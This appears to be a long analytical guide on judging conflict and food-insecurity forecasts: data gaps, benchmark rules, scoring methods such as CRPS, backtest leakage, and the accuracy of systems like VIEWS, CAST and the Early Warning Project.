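Ethiopia's government cut phone and internet links to the Tigray region for much of the 2020–22 war. After a blackout, sources may give one death toll for months of fighting. UCDP enters that toll as a single event marked as less clear, and a forecaster must decide which month to assign the deaths to. The model's training data may then show several quiet months followed by one enormous massacre, even though people were dying throughout.

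Missing data can lower hunger totals. The Global Report on Food Crises counted 282 million people in acute food insecurity in 2023 and 266 million in 2025. It warns that part of the drop comes from covering fewer countries, according to the World Hunger Education Service's *New Global Report on Food Crises, 2026* (2026). UN Geneva (2026) reports that fewer countries can produce reliable assessments than at any time in the past decade. Governments restrict some surveys, and donors have stopped paying for others.

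The World Bank's *Global food security monitoring goes dark* (2026) states that 18 of the 65 countries and territories chosen for the global report had no usable data on acute hunger. The bank estimates that about 44 million of the 335 million people in Phase 3 or worse in 2025 were in those places. That is 13%, but the same article states that "nearly one in three" people in crisis areas were outside official monitoring, which is closer to the share of countries and territories without usable data (28%).

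The losses have also affected the surveys. WFP's household interviews fell from 1.1 million in 2024 to 800,000 in 2025. FEWS NET's shutdown in 2025 affected two of its three regular assessment rounds, so the World Bank had only one round to use in its preliminary estimate for the year.

The World Bank article also covers West and Central Africa, where countries use the Cadre Harmonisé, a close relative of the IPC. In the March 2026 round, only two of 18 countries could support the analysis with primary data, meaning data newly collected in the field. The bank attributes this figure to preliminary reporting and does not name the two countries. In the other 16, any phase that analysts assigned must rest on older surveys or indirect evidence. If that evidence included a model's estimates, scoring the same model against those phases would be circular.

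### Four checks before scoring

An evaluator can begin by mapping coverage. For each district and year, the map should show the number of events per million people, the date of the last hunger survey, and whether a blank means zero or unknown. *Conflict, mobility and fragmentation in the African interurban network* (2026) includes a simple version of this check for ACLED. East Africa had the most events, both in total and per million people, and Southern Africa had few on either measure. More populous countries also had more events, with a correlation of 0.59, which could reflect more violence, better reporting or both. The map can show where there are oddly few records, but someone who knows the area has to explain why. Evaluators should then score well-covered and poorly covered areas separately, and exclude events located only by province or country from any test on small grid squares.

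Measuring reporting delay requires a saved copy of each release of the dataset. ACLED's timestamp can't be used for this because it changes whenever someone edits the record. With a year of copies, the evaluator can work out what share of events had arrived after one, two or four weeks, by country and type. A backtest should give the model only the copy that existed on the date of each forecast. If nobody kept copies, only a live test is fair. Epidemiologists use the same kind of record to scale up recent, incomplete case counts, a method called nowcasting. Razakason and colleagues recommend it for conflict data but have not yet built it.

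UCDP gives each event a permanent number, so an evaluator can match the provisional and final versions of the data and score the same forecasts on both. Vesco and colleagues have published software that samples plausible death tolls for any UCDP event. An evaluator can use it to make many alternative versions of the record and score two models on each. If the models' ranking often changes, the difference between their scores is too small to choose one over the other.

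The last check is to score the system on a second dataset. The evaluator can test a model trained on UCDP against ACLED's battles, explosions and attacks on civilians that killed at least one person. Its error will probably change because the definitions differ, so the useful test is whether it still beats a simple benchmark forecast and still picks out the same places. Passing is only partly reassuring, because both organisations rely heavily on published reports and an attack that nobody reported will be missing from both datasets. For hunger, the evaluator can score the system on the IPC's phases, FEWS NET's phases and the survey indicators. If it does well only on the IPC's phases, it may have learned the habits of the IPC's analysts, and an agency should find out whether it has before using it to decide who gets food.

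## Scoring a forecast against simple alternatives

Once the records are good enough to score against, an evaluator needs simple rules to compare the system with. An average error of 50 deaths per country per month may be good or bad, depending on how far a simple rule would have missed over the same months. The evaluator should define the question first, then choose the simple rules, test them and the system on past data, and finally compare their forecasts published before the outcome.

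### Fixing the question

A forecasting question specifies what the system predicts, for which area, over what period and how far ahead. Contestants in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge*, for example, forecast UCDP's monthly count of deaths in fighting that involved a state, by country, by grid square or both. Their data ended in April 2024 and their forecasts covered July 2024 to June 2025, so they were predicting 3 to 14 months ahead.

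Period and lead time are easy to confuse. A 60% chance of fighting at some point in the next 12 months is little help to a planner who needs to know about a particular month. The size of the event matters too. Some of the models that the OCHA Centre for Humanitarian Data reviewed in 2022 count one death in a country in a month as conflict, which is too small an event to trigger aid.

*The Currents of Conflict* argues that any yes-or-no line between conflict and peace is artificial, and that forecasters should predict the number of deaths. An agency with a trigger still needs a threshold. If the system gives a probability for each possible number of deaths, the agency can work out the chance of passing any threshold, such as 25 or 1,000 deaths.

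When a forecast uses small grid squares and an attack happens in the square next to the predicted one, most scores count both a false alarm and a miss. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) acknowledges that researchers have not agreed on the right unit or score for such forecasts. An evaluator can often choose both based on the planned action. If one warehouse serves both squares, for example, the test should use the warehouse's service area, so that the system gets credit for the warning.

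### Choosing the simple rules

A benchmark forecast is a rule simple enough to apply in a spreadsheet. An agency has little reason to pay for a system that can't beat one. The VIEWS organisers scored four benchmarks at country level for 2018 to 2023. The table gives their average CRPS, which measures how far a whole forecast distribution lies from the outcome, so lower scores are better.

| Rule | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | Average, 2018–23 |
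|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always zero deaths | 23.02 | 120.97 | 53.54 | 56.84 |
| No change: repeat the last month with data | 9.48 | 131.02 | 678.96 | 158.16 |
| Historical average: draw from all countries' past 20 years | 22.46 | 120.25 | 52.72 | 56.17 |
| Own recent past: draw from the country's last 12 months | 9.15 | 124.00 | 50.36 | 49.36 |

The score for "always zero" is the average number of deaths per country per month, so it rises in a deadly year even though the rule is the same. Evaluators should therefore compare scores only when they cover the same places and months.

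The "no change" forecast beat the "always zero" forecast every year from 2018 to 2021, but it did very badly in 2023. The data for the 2023 forecasts ended in October 2022, the last full month of the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region, so "no change" probably predicted that the war's deaths would continue throughout 2023.

The historical average gives every country the same forecast, whether it is Norway or Ukraine. It may be well calibrated for the world as a whole, but it cannot help anyone choose between countries. Yet it had the best score of the four in 2022, so an evaluator who tested only on that year would have picked it.

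Over the six years, the rule that forecasts from the country's own recent past did best, scoring 13% better than "always zero". The organisers added this rule after the contest opened, on the advice of its scoring committee. Without it, a provider with a score of about 51 could truthfully have reported beating "always zero" by 10%, even though a simple forecast made from 12 numbers in a spreadsheet would have scored better.

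A few wars can determine an average like this. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025) reports 57,166 deaths in Ukraine from August 2024 to July 2025, against 10,506 in Sudan. A single-number forecast that was 10% too low for Ukraine all year would lose about as many points as one that missed five new wars of 1,100 deaths each. The evaluator should therefore also look at the scores without the two or three deadliest countries.

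### Testing on the past, then on the future

A backtest must move forward in time and give the system only what a forecaster would have had. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test of an entry to the VIEWS challenge. To forecast 2018, the team stopped the data at October 2017, to match the gap live forecasters would face. December 2018 is 14 months after that cut-off, so each training example for that month's forecast paired the conditions in one month with the deaths 14 months later. The last month of conditions they could use was therefore August 2016. They repeated the test for each year up to 2023.

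Researchers running a backtest know what happened and can keep changing a model until it does well, which live forecasts prevent. At the start of the live year, the VIEWS organisers published the contestants' methods and forecasts in a paper, which they compared to a pre-analysis plan, where researchers commit to a method before they see results. They gave the live year and the backtest about equal weight. In February 2025, partway through the live year, PRIO reported that the benchmark based on the last 12 months led the rankings for both countries and squares.

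Weather forecasters can test their systems much faster than conflict forecasters can. In a competition that began in 2025, teams send ECMWF, the European weather centre, new forecasts every week for the weather about three and four weeks ahead, and the centre ranks them publicly. A conflict forecaster may wait years for enough new wars to test a system, so agencies should ask providers to start publishing forecasts early and to keep every old one.

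### What each score rewards

In the VIEWS challenge, 87% of country-months and 99% of square-months had no deaths. A rule that always predicts no deaths would therefore be 99% accurate on square-months. Precision and recall avoid this problem because neither counts correct predictions of no deaths.

Precision and recall both depend on the threshold for raising an alarm, so evaluators draw a precision-recall curve. They start with a threshold too high to raise any alarms, then lower it step by step and plot precision against recall each time. The area under the curve summarizes how well the system ranks violent cases above quiet ones. Random guessing gives an area about equal to the base rate, so an area of 0.30 is impressive if 1% of cases are violent and poor if 25% are.

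Providers often quote the area under the ROC curve, which plots recall against the share of quiet cases that got a false alarm. Catching 80% of new wars with false alarms in 5% of quiet cases looks excellent on that curve, even though only 16% of alarms were right in the example of 170 countries and two new wars a year.

The precision-recall curve depends only on the order of the cases. If a system halved all its probabilities, the curve would stay the same, but an agency that acts at 20% would stop acting in many places where it should. The Brier score is sensitive to this error. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. A 10% forecast scores 0.01 if nothing happens and 0.81 if the event occurs. Lower is better, but when events are rare, even a forecast that is always zero gets a low score. If 1% of cases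 are violent, it scores 0.01.

A system can do worse than a simple rule on both measures. The OCHA Centre for Humanitarian Data cites a 2020 model from the Water, Peace and Security partnership that had a precision-recall area of 0.42 and a Brier score of 0.084. A rule based only on whether conflict was already under way scored 0.55 and 0.057.

### CRPS, worked through

The Brier score handles yes-or-no events. CRPS extends the same idea to a forecast of how many people will die:

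CRPS = E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|

Here y is the actual number of deaths, X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast, and E means the average over many draws. The first term is the average distance between the forecast and the outcome. The second is half the average distance between two draws, and it rewards forecasters for expressing uncertainty. Without it, a forecaster's best strategy would be to name a single number.

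Suppose a district has a true 10% chance of an attack that kills 100 people next month, and otherwise nobody will die. A forecast of "always zero" has no spread, so its score equals its error, which is 0 in a quiet month and 100 in a month with an attack. Its average score is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.0.

A perfectly calibrated forecast gives a 10% chance of 100 deaths in a month and a 90% chance of none. Its score is the average distance between a draw from the forecast and the actual death toll, minus half the average distance between two independent draws, E|X − X′|. Two draws differ 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9), always by 100, so E|X − X′| is 18 and half of that is 9. In a month with no deaths, the average distance from the actual toll is 10 and the score is 10 − 9 = 1. In a month with 100 deaths, the distance is 90 and the score is 90 − 9 = 81. The average score is therefore 0.9 ×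 1 + 0.1 × 81 = 9.0.

| Forecast | Score if quiet | Score if 100 die | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 0 | 100 | 10.0 |
| 10% chance of 100 deaths (correct) | 1 | 81 | 9.0 |
| 20% chance of 100 deaths | 4 | 64 | 10.0 |
| Exactly 10 deaths | 10 | 90 | 18.0 |

The correct forecast is the best possible, yet it scores only 10% better than "always zero". It is far more useful, however. Suppose a $1 million action would avert a $20 million loss, so that acting is worthwhile when the chance of the loss is above 5%. Over 100 such months, an agency using the correct forecast would spend $100 million and avert about $200 million in losses, while an agency relying on "always zero" would never act and would avert none.

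The 20% forecast has the same score as "always zero", but it would lead this agency to the right decision every month. It would mislead an agency with a 15% threshold. An evaluator therefore can't choose between two systems on CRPS alone, and also has to check which decisions each would have led the agency to make.

Including districts without deaths shrinks the gap further. If the test includes 99 other districts where nobody dies, and both forecasts give that outcome a 100% probability, the average scores become 0.10 and 0.09.

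The VIEWS organisers also use an interval score, which rewards a narrow range that contains the outcome. Their range leaves out the top and bottom 5% of the forecast, so a forecast that gives a 4% chance of a massacre and otherwise no deaths has a range of zero to zero. It gets the same score as "always zero", which makes the interval score useless for testing warnings of disasters this unlikely.

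### What a tiny difference is worth

Mittermaier and colleagues found that their best models beat the best benchmark on squares by an average CRPS of just 0.007. To judge the size of that gap, they simulated a year of 157,320 square-months, of which 1,277 to 1,683 were violent, as in the real test years. They made near-perfect forecasts for every square-month, then worsened them by swapping some of the forecasts for violent squares with the all-zero forecasts for quiet ones.

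For every 10% of violent cases misplaced, the average CRPS rose by 0.018 in the simulation of 2018 and by 0.027 in that of 2023. A CRPS difference of 0.007 therefore corresponds to misplacing about 3 to 4% of the violent cases, or 45 to 50 square-months a year. When the simulated death counts were also wrong by up to 50, misplacing cases changed the score less than half as much, so the same difference would correspond to more than twice as many misplaced cases.

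Mittermaier and colleagues' simulation only partly supports their conclusion that the improvement is not random variation. It shows that a gap of 0.007 can be large enough to matter, but not whether the gap came from luck. It also left out death counts of 1,000 or more, and the real scores for 2021 and 2022 fell outside its range because a few extreme months dominated them. Better evidence for the conclusion is that their models beat the best benchmark on CRPS in all six test years.

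### How later information gets into a test

Leakage happens when a system in a backtest uses information that nobody had on the forecast date. Revised data are the most common source. Backtesting on saved copies of each data release avoids this problem, but the VIEWS backtests used UCDP's final records, while the live forecasts started from provisional ones. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* also planned to score the live year on provisional data. If a system does worse live than in its backtest, poorer data may therefore account for some of its lost advantage.

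UCDP's minimum of 25 deaths a year causes a less obvious leak. Suppose two armed groups first clash in January and kill five people. The final dataset includes that clash only if fighting between the two groups kills at least 25 people in some calendar year. A model trained on the final data would learn that small first clashes nearly always grow into larger conflicts, because UCDP has left out most of those that didn't. A live forecaster would see many more small clashes that never grow.

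Overlapping periods cause another kind of leakage. When a system forecasts the next 12 months every month, its June and July examples share 11 months of outcomes. If researchers divide the examples at random between training and testing, the training data will contain most of the test outcomes. They need to leave a gap between the training and test periods at least as long as the forecast period, as Mittermaier and colleagues did when they stopped at August 2016.

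Researchers can also leak information by tuning a model on the test data. According to the organisers' summary, Bodentien and Rüter's team in the VIEWS challenge chose how much history to use for each country by minimizing CRPS "in the test set". If that means the years the organisers scored, the backtest overstates the model's accuracy, and only the live year is a fair test.

If someone asks a language model trained on text from 2025 to estimate, as of March 2023, the chance of war in Sudan, its answer may draw on reports of the war that broke out that April. Telling the model to ignore later events doesn't remove them from its training. Evaluators can test only on events after the training data end, but few wars begin in the months that remain, and the test may not work for a newer model trained on more recent text. If the model can search the web, it may also find pages edited after the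 forecast date. Better results on events before the training cut-off than on events after it suggest that the model used information from after the forecast date. Evaluators can avoid the problem by asking about events whose outcomes aren't yet known.

### Scoring onsets separately

A forecast can have a good average score and still fail to predict any onsets. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 country-months, 130 are violent. Of these, 120 follow another violent month and 10 are onsets. Another 10 months are non-violent but follow a violent one. A forecast of "no change" from the previous month would raise 130 alarms, 120 of them correct. Its precision and recall would both be 92%, but it would miss every onset.

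The evaluator first has to define an onset. One definition that the OCHA Centre for Humanitarian Data cites is a month with at least 25 battle deaths after 24 months without one. The evaluator then divides the cases by what people knew on the forecast date. For countries that had been quiet for 24 months, the test is whether the system predicted an onset. For the rest, the test is whether it could tell which conflicts would grow, continue or stop. Each new war should count once. If a war lasts from March to December, a system that predicted it gets credit for one onset, not ten.

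Dropping the quiet places after the event can improve a model's rank while hiding its false alarms. When Mittermaier and colleagues ranked their main model against five benchmarks in each country, it came fifth on CRPS. In any given year, nearly half of the countries had no deaths, and there a forecast of zero scored better than the model's small chance of violence. When they kept only the countries and years with deaths, the model came first. But a system that predicted heavy violence everywhere could also do well on that test, because the test leaves out all its false alarms. Choosing the groups before the outcome is known avoids this.

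Onsets are rare, so test results are uncertain. If a system caught 6 of 10 onsets, its recall was 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%. Beating a rival on 10 onsets is therefore very weak evidence that a provider's system is better.

### The minimum table of results

An evaluator should ask the provider for every line below, once for onsets and once for continuing violence. Each score should appear next to the four simple rules' scores on the same cases.

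| Result | What the provider should show | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Cases and events | Number of each, and the base rate | So few onsets that one or two would change the result |
| CRPS, for death counts | Each year separately, with and without the deadliest countries | The whole advantage comes from one year or one war |
| Brier score, for yes-or-no events | The score, and how often events followed forecasts of 0–5%, 5–10%, 10–20% and so on | Events happen much more or less often than stated |
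| Precision-recall area | The area and the whole curve | The area is close to the base rate |
| Precision and recall at the agency's own threshold | Hits, misses and false alarms per year | The provider chose the threshold after seeing the results |
| Data used in the backtest | Date of each data release, the gap before each test period, and the end of any language model's training data | The provider used today's records for past forecasts |
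| Live forecasts | Every forecast since publication began, scored in the same way | Some months are missing, or the live scores are much worse than the backtest |

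## The accuracy of conflict and atrocity forecasts

The four best-known conflict forecasting systems predict different things, so they cannot be ranked in a single table. VIEWS forecasts deaths, CAST forecasts events, ConflictForecast mainly forecasts the chance of violence, and the Early Warning Project forecasts new mass killings. VIEWS has been tested most thoroughly, because its team has twice invited rival forecasters to predict the same wars.

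Those contests and later research show that models are fairly good at predicting where fighting will continue. But they are only slightly better than a rule as simple as "expect what happened there in the past 12 months", and sometimes no better. They still tend to miss new wars.

### How VIEWS makes a forecast

VIEWS is an ensemble, a system that combines the forecasts of many separate models. *Beyond Closed Doors* (Zakotianskyi, 2025), a master's thesis that tries to reproduce the leading systems, reports that these models draw on different groups of inputs. Combining models helps because they make different mistakes. If one forecasts 130 deaths, another forecasts 80, and 100 people die, the average of 105 is closer than either forecast.

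*United they stand* (Vesco, Hegre and colleagues, 2022) describes the first VIEWS contest, in which contestants forecast changes in violence in Africa from October 2020 to March 2021. According to PRIO, the combined forecast of all the entries was significantly better than the average single entry, which is easier to beat than the best one.

Accounts of that contest differ on how the models did against a forecast of no change. PRIO wrote that models could learn to predict changes better than a baseline. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge*, which shares some authors with the PRIO account, states that most of the models did worse than the no-change forecast on common scores. Both accounts can be true if a few strong models did better than that forecast.

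One version of VIEWS may not be as accurate as the last. The model in ViEWS's *Technical report presenting the new prediction model* (2022) used commercial data that the team planned to drop from the public system. The team has since rewritten its software, and PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026) reports that the new version produces all the public forecasts. An evaluator should therefore ask for separate accuracy scores for the forecasts made with the new version.

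### The 2023/24 prediction challenge

The second contest drew 23 models from 13 teams (PRIO, 2024). The teams submitted their forecasts in June 2024, and the organisers scored them as UCDP released its counts for July 2024 to June 2025. The organisers based the main ranking on CRPS and also used the interval score and the ignorance score. The ignorance score depends only on how much probability a forecast gave to the range that contained the outcome, such as 11 to 25 deaths.

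Some teams used neural networks. One grouped armed actors that fight in similar ways, and another looked for past conflicts in which monthly deaths had followed a similar pattern. Drauz and Becker submitted one of the simplest entries, which used the spread of each country's recent death counts as its forecast, so it cannot predict a change of trend. The 12-month rule that the organisers later added uses the same idea.

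Benchmarks of this kind led the live rankings in February 2025. At the country level, according to PRIO, the closest rival was a model by Randahl and Vegelius, which sorts countries into states of conflict and simulates how they move between those states. A regression model by Brandt came next. Both models depend heavily on a country's own history of violence. Anyone choosing a country-level model should check the final order on the VIEWS leaderboard, since one new war in the last months could have changed the rankings.

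For squares, the models built by Mittermaier and colleagues at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich finished first among the teams' entries over the full live year. The organisers list the benchmarks separately, so this result does not show that the models overtook the benchmark that was ahead of them in February.

The Munich team's main model works in two steps. A classifier estimates the probability that anyone will die in a given square and month. A second model, trained only on violent months, estimates how many people would die if there were violence. The team combines the two estimates into a list of 1,000 possible outcomes. If the classifier gives a 7% chance of violence, 70 of the outcomes come from the second model and the other 930 are zeros. The team also tried a separate model for each of six regions in Africa and the Middle East, but this did slightly worse than one model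 for the whole area.

The table shows how much this adds in the backtest by comparing the main model's CRPS with that of the best of five simple rules in each year (lower is better).

| Year | Best simple rule | Munich model | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.144 | 0.130 | 10% |
| 2019 | 0.107 | 0.101 | 5% |
| 2020 | 0.123 | 0.118 | 4% |
| 2021 | 0.928 | 0.925 | 0.4% |
| 2022 | 1.131 | 1.127 | 0.3% |
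| 2023 | 0.223 | 0.215 | 4% |

The comparison is slightly unfair to the model, because nobody could have known in advance which rule would be best. In four of the years the best rule used the last 12 months in the square and its neighbours, and in the other two it was a draw from the past 20 years. The model's average score over the six years was about 3% better than that of the neighbours rule. The gains were smallest in 2021 and 2022, when a few extreme months dominated every score.

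On the ignorance score, the model's lead over the 12-month rules is smaller than it appears in Mittermaier and colleagues' table. They give the rule based on a square's own last 12 months a score of about 0.86 in every year, whereas the organisers give it 0.08 to 0.10. This is probably because the rule provides only 12 possible outcomes, and the organisers stretch every forecast to 1,000 before scoring it. In a month when nobody dies, a forecast of 12 zeros scores about 0.82 without stretching and 0.014 with it. On the organisers' figures, the model still scores slightly better than the rule each year, at 0.07 to 0.09.

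### Newer models tested against VIEWS

The strongest claim to have beaten VIEWS comes from *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)*. For each forecast, DynAttn takes about four years of monthly data on conflict, climate, population and the economy. It learns a weight for each input and can remove an input by setting its weight to zero. A small neural network then summarises the monthly data and estimates, for each of the next 12 months, the expected number of deaths and the chance that deaths will pass a threshold, such as 25 in a country.

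The researchers tested DynAttn on the months from August 2024 to July 2025. They used the root mean squared error, which gives large misses extra weight. For countries, DynAttn's error averaged about 191 deaths over the 12 months, compared with about 407 for VIEWS. For grid squares, DynAttn's forecasts accounted for an average of 58% of the variation in deaths, compared with 17% for VIEWS.

The two systems may have been forecasting different things. DynAttn's target includes deaths in all three of UCDP's types of violence, while the main VIEWS forecasts cover only fighting that involves a state. Mexico, where much of the killing is between criminal groups, had 10,029 deaths in the test year. But the difference in targets can't explain the whole gap in error. Even if VIEWS had forecast no deaths in Mexico, correcting that would lower its error one month ahead only from about 282 to about 275,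 compared with 105 for DynAttn.

The bigger weakness is that the researchers compared DynAttn with VIEWS and four other models, but not with a simple rule. Two of the four failed completely, and one had an error of about 6 × 10⁵³ deaths when forecasting seven months ahead. A forecast that repeated the last 12 months would probably have done much better than these models, since the heaviest losses were in wars already under way, such as Ukraine's. Each score covers a single month, so "12 months ahead" means July 2025 alone. The researchers also tested the models on past data rather than live.

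Canada's defence department is running a contest that may provide a fairer test. In it, 10 teams forecast deaths and provide machine-generated explanations of their forecasts. VIEWS prepared the training data, which DynAttn also used. PRIO expected the contest to end in 2026.

*Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) introduces HydraNet, a neural network that uses only the location and timing of past violence, with no political or economic data. It beat the 2020 version of VIEWS on average precision, a measure close to the area under the precision-recall curve, for fighting that involves a state, fighting between non-state groups and attacks on civilians. Tests of DynAttn similarly showed that slow-changing inputs such as political and economic data added little to forecasts up to a year ahead. An agency that mainly wants to know where current violence will continue may therefore not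 need a large and expensive collection of data. But the 2020 version of VIEWS is now six years old, and *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* does not test HydraNet on full forecast distributions.

### CAST's good and bad months

CAST is trained on ACLED's records since January 2018. It forecasts provinces and countries separately, so ACLED adjusts the forecasts to make the province totals match the country totals. Suppose CAST forecasts 10, 20 and 30 events in a country's three provinces, 60 in total, but 50 for the country as a whole. With equal weights, ACLED would lower each province's forecast by 2.5 and raise the country's by 2.5, so that both totals were 52.5. In practice, ACLED weights the forecasts differently, so some change more than others.

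CAST bases its high and low scenarios on its past errors in each place. These scenarios work well where violence regularly rises and falls. But in a province that has always been quiet, past forecasts of no violence were always right, so the high scenario will also be close to zero until the first attack.

ACLED publishes CAST's errors, including large ones. For December 2024, CAST forecast 16,227 events worldwide, and ACLED (2025) recorded 2,677 fewer, an error of 16%. Explosions and other remote attacks, such as shelling and air strikes, fell 3,078 short of their forecast, so battles and attacks on civilians together must have exceeded theirs by about 400. A ceasefire between Israel and Hezbollah had begun on 27 November, which may account for part of the shortfall. CAST's inputs include peace agreements, but a model trained on past ceasefires can't predict with certainty whether a new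 one will hold.

In May 2025, by contrast, CAST forecast too few events. ACLED (2025) recorded 1,184 more than the 14,583 forecast, an error of 8%. India, which exchanged missile and drone strikes with Pakistan that month, was among the countries where the forecast was too low. ACLED attributed the global error mainly to 348 extra attacks on civilians, but that can't be right. The other 836 events were battles or explosions, so at least one of those two types must have added more than 400.

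As late reports reach ACLED, the forecast's excess for December 2024 will shrink and its shortfall for May 2025 will grow. Errors in different countries can also cancel out in a worldwide total. Among countries with at least 20 events, only eight came within 5% of their forecast in December, and only five did in May.

CAST's dashboard shows each forecast next to the place's average over a period the user chooses, such as the past 12 months. That average could serve as a benchmark, but the two monthly reports give only CAST's own errors. An agency can make the comparison itself by saving both numbers each month and checking which was closer to the actual outcome in the provinces where it works.

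### News text and language models

ConflictForecast uses news to try to detect short-term changes in risk that slower data miss. Infant mortality and type of government may show which countries are fragile, but they barely change from month to month. News coverage can change within days, including in countries with no recent violence. Zakotianskyi cites research by Chadefaux that found signs of coming wars between states in news reports up to about a week beforehand. That may be enough time to move staff, but it is too short for an aid shipment.

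The ConflictForecast team entered its news-based model in the VIEWS challenge, but PRIO did not name the entry among the leaders in February 2025. This is weak evidence against using news, because CRPS mostly rewards getting the size of continuing wars right, while the news topics are mainly meant to help predict new ones.

Outsiders have had trouble checking the system. Zakotianskyi reports that the team has released no new code since 2022 and that the data it shared in 2024 starts in 2010, which leaves out about 60% of the training data. He rebuilt the rest from UCDP and other public data, without the news topics. His open models matched or slightly beat the precision-recall scores of the existing systems. An evaluator considering one of his models should ask for its score on outbreaks in countries without recent violence, where the news topics ought to matter most.

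Language models can do more with news than count topics. ConfliBERT, which Brandt and colleagues trained on text about political violence, sorts reports of events more accurately than general models such as the standard BERT. But BERT dates from 2018, so the comparison doesn't show how ConfliBERT performs against today's models. Croicu and von der Maase used a similar kind of network to represent armed groups by how news articles describe them, then forecast whether violence between two groups would rise or fall. Zakotianskyi describes the warnings as faster and more specific than those of models based on countries' slow-changing characteristics.

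In these projects, language models turn text into data for a forecast. None of the 13 teams in the VIEWS challenge asked a chatbot to make the forecast itself, such as by estimating the chance of war in Chad. Current models may be good at this, but skill at sorting reports is not evidence that they are.

A fair trial would ask the chatbot the same question about some 190 countries every month, before the outcome is known, and compare its score with that of the 12-month rule. That would produce over 2,000 answers a year, though only a handful would concern new wars. The evaluator would also need to record the model version behind each answer and stop the chatbot from looking up the public VIEWS forecasts, because otherwise a good score might only show that it can find and repeat them.

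The same test could include human analysts. In the German foreign ministry's PREVIEW system, regional experts already add their judgement to statistical forecasts. The ministry does not publish the system's workings, so outsiders can't tell whether the experts improve the forecasts. To find out, an agency could have its analysts write down a probability before and after they see the model's forecast, then score both probabilities and the forecast itself.

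### A missed attack and a false alarm

One of the Munich model's worst misses was in a grid square in Cameroon, near the Nigerian border. More than 99% of the outcomes it considered possible there for 2018 had zero deaths, but many people died. The model never gives a chance of exactly zero, so it had not ruled out the violence, but its forecast gave people deciding where to send help no reason to choose that square.

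One miss like this does not prove that the probabilities were wrong. If a perfectly calibrated model gave each of 150,000 square-months a 0.5% chance of violence, about 750 would still turn violent. The model is overconfident about peace only if the share that turns violent is well above the stated chance.

In another square, the model forecast a small but noticeable chance of violence during 2018, but nobody died. Mittermaier and colleagues found that such false alarms usually occur in clusters of squares close to active fighting, where violence reaches some squares and not others. The model can identify an area at risk but can't reliably predict which squares in it will see violence. Its forecasts may be good enough to decide whether a regional hospital needs more blood and surgeons, but they give the people of one village little reason to leave.

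VIEWS has also produced false alarms. *The geometry of conflict* compares forecasts for the border between Kenya and Somalia in the first half of 2023. VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 squares, but only seven squares had that many, so at least 12 of its predictions were false alarms. ShapeFinder, the model that the paper introduces, predicted eight such squares.

ShapeFinder looks for past conflicts that spread over the map in a similar way and uses what happened next as its forecast. It measures similarity by how far the deaths in one conflict would have to move, across the map and through time, to match the pattern of another. For the Kenya–Somalia border, it found matches in Egypt, Algeria and the Mali–Niger border. In all of them, one small area suffered steady violence, and outbreaks in the squares around it rarely lasted more than a few months. For the same border,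 VIEWS predicted a blurred version of the previous year's violence.

Part of this difference may come from the kind of number VIEWS reports. Suppose 100 people will die in one of ten squares, and each square is equally likely. The expected number of deaths is 10 in every square, so a correct map of expected deaths would show all ten squares above seven, although only one will be. A map of the chance of passing seven deaths would show 10% in each square. The paper's author also chose the example, and a count of eight against seven does not show that ShapeFinder picked the right squares. ShapeFinder did beat VIEWS over the whole test, but on single-number forecasts, not on the full range of outcomes.

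### Why continuing wars are easier

An ongoing war leaves a detailed record that a model can use. The armed groups, front lines and grievances usually persist from one month to the next, so last month's deaths are a good guide to this month's. Mittermaier and colleagues point out that earlier violence also serves as a proxy for unmeasured causes. Before an outbreak, the record contains only zeros, as it does for places that will stay peaceful.

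Forecasting models have very few examples to learn from. Violence is rare in any given map square and month, and the first months of new conflicts are rarer still. Two countries with similar poverty, politics and history can have very different outcomes because a coup fails in one or a commander in the other decides to march on the capital. The causes of conflict also change over time, which makes older examples less useful.

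Forecasts also become less accurate further into the future. HydraNet's average precision fell from about 0.6 at the start of its forecast period to below 0.25 by the end, and its errors on other measures rose sharply after the first year. A planner who uses a 36-month forecast should ask for its score at 36 months, because an average over all the months would hide the decline.

The VIEWS organisers asked for forecasts of the whole range of outcomes, but such forecasts do not solve the timing problem. A model that gives a 10% chance of war every month for three years can be well calibrated without helping anyone choose which month to act in.

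### Ranking countries when timing fails

The usual reply is that much useful work can be done long before anyone knows when violence will start. An embassy can learn which local groups are most at risk, and an aid agency can agree evacuation plans with community leaders. Forecasting systems are better at showing where the danger is than when violence will occur. Their forecasts for a square seldom rise and fall with the actual violence, but Mittermaier and colleagues found that they usually show the general level of danger there correctly.

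The Early Warning Project forecasts atrocities using a logistic regression with about 20 predictors, according to Zakotianskyi. The model multiplies each predictor by a weight, adds up the results for a country and converts the sum into a probability. A penalty for large weights makes the model less likely to fit chance patterns in the historical data. The project ranks countries once a year, so a crisis that develops in the spring will not affect the ranking until the next edition.

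Since mass killings are rare, most countries on such a list will look like false alarms in any one year. An evaluator should therefore measure the list's recall, or hit rate, which is the share of new mass killings that began in countries then on the list. A random list of 30 of the 168 countries would catch about 18%. A harder benchmark to beat is a list of the countries where armed groups have killed the most civilians in recent years, which anyone could make from public data.

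Even over ten years, there would be too few new mass killings to establish how accurate the rankings are, and a single success or miss is almost no evidence either way.

The ranking may also add little to what a foreign ministry already knows, because most of the conditions that put a country on the list change slowly and the same names tend to return. To test this, officials could write down their own 30 countries before they open the ranking. The countries that appear only on the museum's list are the ones worth discussing. After several years, the ministry could compare how many killings had occurred in the countries on each list.

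### War deaths and attacks on civilians

An accurate forecast of war deaths may still poorly predict danger to civilians. The VIEWS challenge counted only deaths in fighting that involved a state. If a militia had entered a village and shot 200 unarmed people, the correct forecast would have been zero, and a team that predicted the massacre would have lost points.

The totals also include soldiers, and most of the deaths in Ukraine occur in battle, so a forecast that deaths there will fall could mean a quieter front line even as missile attacks on cities increase. In Mexico, a system that forecasts only fighting with the state could be accurate and still show little danger in a year with more than 10,000 violent deaths.

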